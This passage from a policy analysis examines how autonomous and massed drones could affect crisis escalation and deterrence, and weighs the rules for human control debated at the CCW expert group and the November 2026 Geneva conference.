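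RAND did not run a matching game without autonomous weapons, so we cannot tell whether the same players would have fought anyway. The game is useful for finding ways a crisis might escalate, but it is weak evidence that autonomy makes escalation more likely. Lin-Greenberg's smaller exercise isolates the cause it studies much better, although it covers only one decision.

The game also suggests a trade-off between safety and military initiative. RAND's researchers thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, because people could intervene and losing machines mattered less than losing people. They thought it was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, but they spent much of the game reacting to China.

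People may refuse to hand over control even when a wargame gives them a reason to. The news feature *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a Hoover Institution wargame about a crisis over Taiwan, in which players could switch on an AI system to coordinate the defence of China's ships. The system had been 95 percent accurate in tests. All the groups still required a person to approve its fire, and none changed this as the crisis got worse. Their choice is modest evidence that people want to keep control in a crisis. The system later malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway, but this was scripted, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail.

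### Misread intentions

A government in a crisis has to work out whether its rival is preparing to attack, making a threat or making a mistake. Autonomous weapons make this harder, because a strange move might come from an order, a fault or software that followed an order too literally. This ambiguity made the single destroyer in RAND's game confusing.

Players in that game also signalled resolve by changing how much their weapons could do by themselves. For example, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise, but China only watched. In a real crisis a rival might not notice the change, because a ship looks the same from outside whichever mode its software is in.

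If a rival does notice, the signal could be powerful. In a 2019 paper, Horowitz imagined that Kennedy had enforced the 1962 blockade of Cuba with machines programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. Moscow could no longer have hoped that Kennedy would back down. But Kennedy could not have made an exception for a captain who misunderstood his orders, and Horowitz doubts that leaders would willingly give up such control.

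Rules that help crews avoid accidents may not apply when one side has no crew. CNAS (2024) describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel on an uncrewed American aircraft and flew in front of it. These maneuvers would have violated an agreement between the two countries if the American aircraft had carried a crew. Experts in another wargame worried that such gaps could lead to accidents or escalation driven by algorithms (Breaking Defense, 2024).

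Leaders may also react differently to an autonomous drone than to a piloted one. In survey experiments presented at the Cato Institute, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that the use of AI by either side significantly affected how American national security practitioners made decisions in a crisis. The Predator results therefore may not apply to weapons that choose their own targets.

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played out simulated nuclear crises and often treated nuclear weapons as a legitimate option. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that the game's objectives may explain this better than the models' own tendencies, but it had too few runs to be conclusive. Both studies concern language models as strategic advisers, so they do not show how a drone would behave or how a government would respond to one.

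### How wars widen

Iran's attacks on Israel, American bases and the Gulf states in 2026 show that cheap drones can spread a war. A country with only a few expensive missiles might have had to choose between these targets. Without drones, Iran might still have attacked its neighbours, but it could not have kept up so many attacks as cheaply.

The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 gives mixed evidence. The two nuclear-armed countries used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds that the fighting crossed earlier thresholds in geographic reach and weapons used. But it stopped after four days, amid heavy American diplomacy. The Diplomat (2025) describes a "stability-instability paradox", in which drones and other precise weapons encouraged limited attacks and tit-for-tat responses while both sides signalled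 restraint.

Officials may be too quick to conclude that they had the India-Pakistan crisis under control. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* calls it the most dangerous in a quarter of a century and argues that much of the fighting was improvised. India and Pakistan also used jets, missiles and artillery, so we cannot tell whether drones kept the conflict short or extended its reach.

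Wars may also be harder to end if the losses are mostly machines. *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that states will still try to kill people because human suffering has the greatest effect on an enemy's political will. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that, politically, "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". If this is right, a state that cannot win by destroying drones may attack cities instead. Russia's drone attacks on Ukrainian cities fit this argument, but states bombed cities long before they had drones.

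Drones could contribute to the gravest form of escalation, the use of nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz explains that drones could watch mobile missile launchers continuously and help an attacker destroy them. A state that feared losing its launchers might feel pressure to use them first. Fast conventional attacks could also lead a government to let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, in case it lost the ability to give the order.

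Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt this outcome. Leaders usually want to keep control over nuclear weapons, and militaries want systems that work. He thinks a state that is confident it could retaliate after any attack has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI. Missile submarines at sea give some states that confidence, since flying drones cannot easily find them. States with only a few launchers on land have more to fear from an attack. Horowitz says there is too little evidence to measure the effect, because states have barely begun to add AI to their nuclear forces.

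### Can numbers prevent a war?

Large numbers of drones might also deter an attack. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons, cheap enough to lose in combat, to help defend Taiwan, because jamming could make communication with them impossible. If China expected thousands of drones to attack its invasion ships, it might decide not to invade. A defender with many cheap weapons can also keep fighting after losing some of them.

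The dissertation on robots and war partly supports this. It advises the United States to improve its chances of winning and make its forces cheaper to mobilise, because both would make its promises to defend other countries more credible. Making the fighting itself cheaper would do less to deter an attack.

But restraint after drone losses can weaken deterrence. An attacker can expect the United States to retaliate for the killing of American troops, but may hope to destroy American drones without retaliation. For this reason, RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although allies might not see a switch to drones as a weaker commitment. Because the loss of drones might not bring the United States into a war, they would have to deter mainly by being able to stop the attack.

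How a defender stores its drones matters as much as how many it has. Ten thousand drones in three warehouses near a port would give an invader a good reason to strike first. The same drones in hundreds of hidden sites would be much harder to destroy, so the defender could wait for the invasion to begin before using them.

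## Which rules could preserve human control over massed weapons?

Storing drones in hundreds of hidden sites protects them from a first strike, but it also keeps other states from counting them, let alone finding out what their software can do. Any rule on autonomous weapons has to work despite this. The rules governments are discussing also differ in how much fighting power a state would lose by obeying them.

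### The experts' draft

Most of these rules appear in a text that government experts spent three years drafting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 the parties told the experts to write elements of an "instrument", which need not be a treaty. By September 2026 more than 70 states had accepted the result as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 states had joined a statement saying the same.

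The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the draft as it stood that December. (GGE stands for the Group of Governmental Experts, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists what states should do to ensure it:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
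- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning during it
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The wording on control became weaker over time. A version from November 2024 would have prohibited the use of such weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A year later, the draft described control as "needed" and the measures as ones states "should" take. At the last session, in September 2026, the chair changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records the disagreement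 over this change. Israel thought the old phrase suggested that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could mean a machine controlling itself.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the new definition, which covers any combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention. Another United Nations transcript records two clarifications by the chair. First, the definition applies to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Second, a weapon that chooses among targets of a given class is still autonomous, whereas a formation that the attackers have chosen themselves is a specific group of targets. The Pentagon's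 directive makes much the same distinction.

The table applies six kinds of rule to the earlier example of 500 drones that search for an hour without anyone approving individual strikes.

| Rule | Hunting armour in open country | Hunting fighters in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | Allowed | Banned |
| Limits on area, time and attacks | Allowed within the limits | Allowed within the limits |
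| Required recall | Allowed with a working link | Allowed with a working link |
| Cap of 20 drones per supervisor | Needs 25 supervisors | Needs 25 supervisors |
| Testing and logging | Allowed if the drones pass | Drones would probably fail |
| Agreements to avoid incidents | No effect in wartime | No effect in wartime |

### Banning weapons that target people

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and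 armed groups would get the weapons. The December draft contains no such ban.

An army that accepted the ban could no longer attack infantry with drones that have no link to a pilot. It could still attack soldiers with piloted drones, including those that steer themselves into a person the pilot has selected. It could also send autonomous drones after tanks, radars and ships, even though people inside them would die. The ban would therefore weaken an army only slightly in a war at sea or against distant missile launchers, but much more along a front like Ukraine's, where infantry are a main target and jamming is heavy.

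The working paper would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops is a lawful target only while it carries them, and software could attack it after the troops have left. This second limit might constrain an army more than the first, because armies move many of their supplies in ordinary trucks.

Investigators can sometimes recover a drone's target categories from its wreckage, as Ukrainian experts say they did after the Zaporizhzhia attack. But a program that recognises people is poor evidence of a violation. A drone also has to recognise people to avoid them, and a program that attacks people might differ from one that avoids them by a single line of code.

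### Limits on area, time and number of attacks

Limits on area and time cost most in the case where autonomy is most useful, the search for a distant mobile launcher.

Suppose a launcher 300 kilometres away can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, and the attacker knows exactly where it is when the drone takes off. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour arrives after an hour and 40 minutes. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 67 kilometres of its original position, an area of about 14,000 square kilometres. A search limit of 1,000 square kilometres would usually rule out the attack unless someone could send the drone a newer position on the way. A jet drone flying at 540 kilometres an hour would have to search only about 1,550 square kilometres. Strict limits on area therefore favour states that can afford faster drones and better reconnaissance.

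The draft sets no maximum area or duration. The ICRC told the experts that this was a reason why states should be able to accept the draft. It is also a weakness, because a state could set a limit of 50,000 square kilometres and three days and claim to comply.

A limit on the number of attacks would matter most for massed drones, if the drafters apply it to the right unit. The December draft limits the number of engagements "that LAWS can undertake autonomously". A one-way drone can attack only once, so 500 separate drones could make 500 attacks while each respected a limit of one. The September definition might allow lawyers to treat a coordinated swarm as a single system, which would then have to stop after its first attack. But it is unclear whether 500 drones that never communicate count as "operating together". A limit on the number of attacks per human order would avoid this problem.

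The chair dropped the reference to the number of engagements during the September session, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway called it a practical way to ensure that results still match what the commander intended, because someone would have to authorise the system again before it continued. The drawback, as with the groups of 50 drones discussed earlier, is that a strong defence might stop each group in turn.

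### Recall and supervision

A duty to keep weapons recallable would rule out drones that stop communicating after launch. This would disadvantage an attacker who wants to avoid detection or expects jamming. An enemy could also try to forge the recall signal.

Human control depends heavily on what a drone does when its link fails. If it has to abort, the enemy can defeat the whole attack by jamming, but if it may continue, people can't recall it when they are most likely to need to. The "and/or" in the December draft leaves this choice open, because a drone with no radio would comply if it destroyed itself after an hour. That would limit how long an error can last, but it wouldn't let anyone stop an attack on a school after ten minutes.

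Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time an operator has to use it. The ability to recall a weapon is most useful when it searches for hours, so a rule could reasonably require that ability only for weapons that stay in the air beyond a set time. This limit would also address Singapore's point to the experts that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air defence system that has seconds to fire.

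Outsiders can partly check whether a drone could have been recalled. A recovered drone with no antenna or cable could not have received a recall order, but one with an antenna may have had its receiver switched off.

The December draft does not cap the number of drones per supervisor. A cap would be simple to write, but it would not reliably limit a supervisor's workload, which depends heavily on how often the drones need a decision. A minimum time per decision would protect human judgment better, though some targets would escape during that time.

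Having people approve each strike need not require many reviewers. If Ukraine launched 583,000 drones a month, the rate its factories might be able to supply, and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the work would take about 4,900 hours, or the full-time work of thirty people. The real number would be several times higher, because targets appear unevenly, at all hours and in hundreds of places. Still, an army that wants people to approve its strikes could probably find enough reviewers. It would be harder to keep communication links working and handle sudden peaks.

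A cap would be among the hardest of these rules to verify, because nobody outside a command post can see how many people are in it or how long they look at a screen.

### Testing and records

Under the December draft, states are to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, review their legality, and review any modification that significantly affects how they choose targets. By July 2026 the draft also required predictability and "traceability", according to the ICRC.

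Good tests take many trials. An army that wants to show its software attacks the wrong object less than 1 percent of the time would need about 300 independent trials without an error. Software with a true error rate of 1 percent would have a 5 percent chance of passing that test. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 error-free trials. In principle, each important update requires a new set of trials, though simulation can reduce the number of flights.

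If an army has to update its drones every six to 12 weeks, as in Ukraine, two weeks of testing take up a sixth to a third of each update's useful life. That is a heavy burden in a war, but commanders who fear friendly fire have their own reasons to accept testing, which they lack for most of the other rules.

Records are harder to keep because a one-way drone usually destroys its own. An army could still record on the ground who gave the order, what limits they set and which software version the drone ran. It could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each version with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and it doesn't reveal how the software works. If investigators later recovered a drone with readable software, they could check whether it matched a deposited fingerprint.

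This would partly meet an objection from Turkey, which told the group that nothing in its report should require states to share source code or training data. But a matching fingerprint shows only that nobody changed the program. To learn what the program does, an inspector would still have to test it or read the code. A match also provides no evidence about drones that nobody recovered.

### Agreements between militaries

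States can agree to avoid dangerous encounters without settling any of these questions. Since 1972 the American and Russian navies have had an agreement on how their crews should behave near each other at sea. New agreements could extend such rules to uncrewed craft and set up a channel for explaining that a drone has malfunctioned. Two states that face each other across a border could also promise that their automatic defences will only shoot down incoming weapons, and that a person must order any counterattack. In the earlier example of a flash war, this would stop the automatic escalation after the first response.

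Such agreements have little military downside, because they apply mainly before a war. Each side gives up some freedom to harass the other's drones and perhaps some secrecy about where its automatic defences operate. Compliance is unusually easy to check, since both sides can film and track what aircraft and ships do, whatever software they run. The promise about counterattacks is an exception, because a rival would learn that it was false only when the counterattack came.

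These agreements would reduce the risk of an accidental war but do almost nothing to keep people in charge of choosing targets once a war has begun.

### Can anyone verify a limit on software?

Inspectors can count missile silos because nobody can build one overnight, but an army might turn thousands of piloted drones into autonomous weapons in an evening and turn them back before an inspection.

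The September definition closes part of this gap because it is based on capability, so it covers a drone that carries software for choosing targets even if the software is switched off. It probably does not cover a drone that has a camera and a computer but not yet the software. If states widened the definition to include every drone that an update could make autonomous, it would cover a large share of all modern drones, including many that only ever fly under a pilot's control.

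Networks cause a similar problem. EJIL: Talk! points out that one sensor may find a target, a second computer may confirm it and a separate weapon may strike it, in combinations that change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then list a state's autonomous weapons in advance. A literal reading of the definition might also require legal reviews of sensors and software that are not weapons.

Verifying compliance before a war is therefore unlikely to work for most of these rules. Evidence collected after an attack is more promising, as the Zaporizhzhia wreckage showed, but a drone may leave little behind, and the victim's government usually controls what is left.

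Rules can still have some effect without inspections. Most of the law of war, including the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, doesn't provide for them. A written rule gives officers grounds to refuse an order, affects what companies are willing to sell and makes it harder for allies to ignore violations. Such rules work best when cheating brings little advantage, as with blinding lasers. An army that is losing a war because it lacks autonomous drones would gain much more from cheating.

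### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Some analysts would treat large autonomous swarms more like chemical weapons than aircraft. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a paper for a US Air Force research centre, compares such swarms with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by how much harm they can do, whether they can spare civilians, and how they kill.

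A big enough swarm passes the first test, since 10,000 drones with large bombs could kill enough people to meet any definition. Swarms in general fail the second because people may still choose the targets, but Kallenborn thinks armed, *fully autonomous* swarms pass it because software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. No swarm passes the third, since drones kill with ordinary explosives and bullets. Kallenborn still concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms belong in the category.

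The argument about harm is weak. Ten thousand crewed bombers or artillery pieces could also kill enormous numbers of people, but nobody calls an artillery piece a weapon of mass destruction. The size of the force can cause mass casualties, but a single small drone cannot destroy a city the way a single nuclear bomb can.

The argument about civilians is better, but it depends on where the drones are sent. Kallenborn accepts that the risk is low where few civilians are present and that warships are easier to recognise than combatants. An autonomous swarm attacking a fleet on the open sea may be more discriminating than a crewed bomber over a town. The paper also relies on a 2012 forecast that even limited visual discrimination might take up to 50 years. Ukrainian drones already recognise dozens of categories of military object, although telling combatants from civilians remains much harder.

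The label would also exclude most cheap massed weapons. A thousand Shaheds flying separately are not a swarm, so they would not count even if they killed more people than a swarm did. The same drones could also move in and out of the category with each software update.

Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would by itself change little in the law. The treaties Kallenborn cites keep such weapons off the seabed and out of orbit, where nobody plans to use quadcopters. The main effect of classification would be political. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 percent of Americans supported military intervention in Syria, but 63 percent supported it if the government there used chemical weapons on its people. A similar stigma might deter swarm attacks on cities. But it could also give governments a new justification for war, based on claims about software that nobody can check.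 A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would address the danger to civilians without that risk.

### Does the law of war already suffice?

Israel told the experts that existing law is enough to regulate any weapon with autonomous capabilities. Jurist reports that Russia took the same view at the November conference and cited its own 2024 working paper on balancing humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

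The best argument for this position is that an attack's legality already depends on its effects, whatever the weapon. A commander who sends 500 drones to hunt fighters in a crowded city, knowing that they will mistake many civilians for fighters, breaks the law today. A new rule would not stop a commander willing to break existing law, but it might forbid a weapon that saves lives, such as an automatic gun protecting a hospital from incoming drones.

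Supporters of new rules can reply that the law is much less clear about the 500 drones in open country. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but it does not settle how old their information may be or how long software may search. Human Rights Watch argues that people have to weigh the two at the time of a specific attack, not long before. Norway similarly told the experts that the duty of constant care requires a fresh assessment when circumstances change.

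Pakistan told the group that under the American proposals, people would carry out their judgment through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed the idea but thought it was not enough if it only meant acting with care, because a diligent commander would then have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". Pakistan wanted people to keep the capacity to carry out their judgment.

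The Red Cross's position is closer to the middle of the debate than its call for a treaty suggests. It told the experts that the law requires human control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon. A commander could control those effects by limiting the weapon before launch. The treaty the Red Cross wants would add the bans and limits that make such control possible.

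China has supported a narrow ban in principle. In a 2022 working paper for the same group, it described "unacceptable" weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to teach themselves new behaviour. If a weapon has to meet all of these conditions, a self-destruct timer might be enough to make it acceptable, and the ban would affect hardly any weapon in use or in testing. Ukraine's domestic rules are stricter and require a person to verify targets, but its tests over Crimea did not follow them.

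Existing law seems sufficient for the clearest cases, such as the city, but not for the open-country case, where two honest military lawyers could reach opposite conclusions. The experts' text would not settle that case either, because much of it restates existing law and it gives no numbers. A treaty would add most if it included the ban on targeting people, a limit on attacks per order and a duty to recall weapons that search for a long time.

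### The November conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the text incomplete but a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that in late October the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee suggested giving negotiators until 2028.

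The proposal had wide support. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though according to Jurist this includes states that are only open to negotiating an instrument. Under the consensus rule, however, a single refusal was enough to block the proposal.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts the week, drawing on Politico and NPR. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. In the final hours, the states that wanted a treaty softened their demands for fear of leaving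 with nothing, and negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

Under the deal, the experts will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and states will decide later whether it binds anyone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down by opposition from big arms producers. The deal still goes beyond a promise to keep talking, because the experts must now produce the text of an instrument and recommend its legal form. But any of the 128 parties can block the result in 2028, just as they could in 2026.

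States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind the countries with the largest programmes, though it might still influence suppliers and smaller armies. Members could also leave if they felt threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia.
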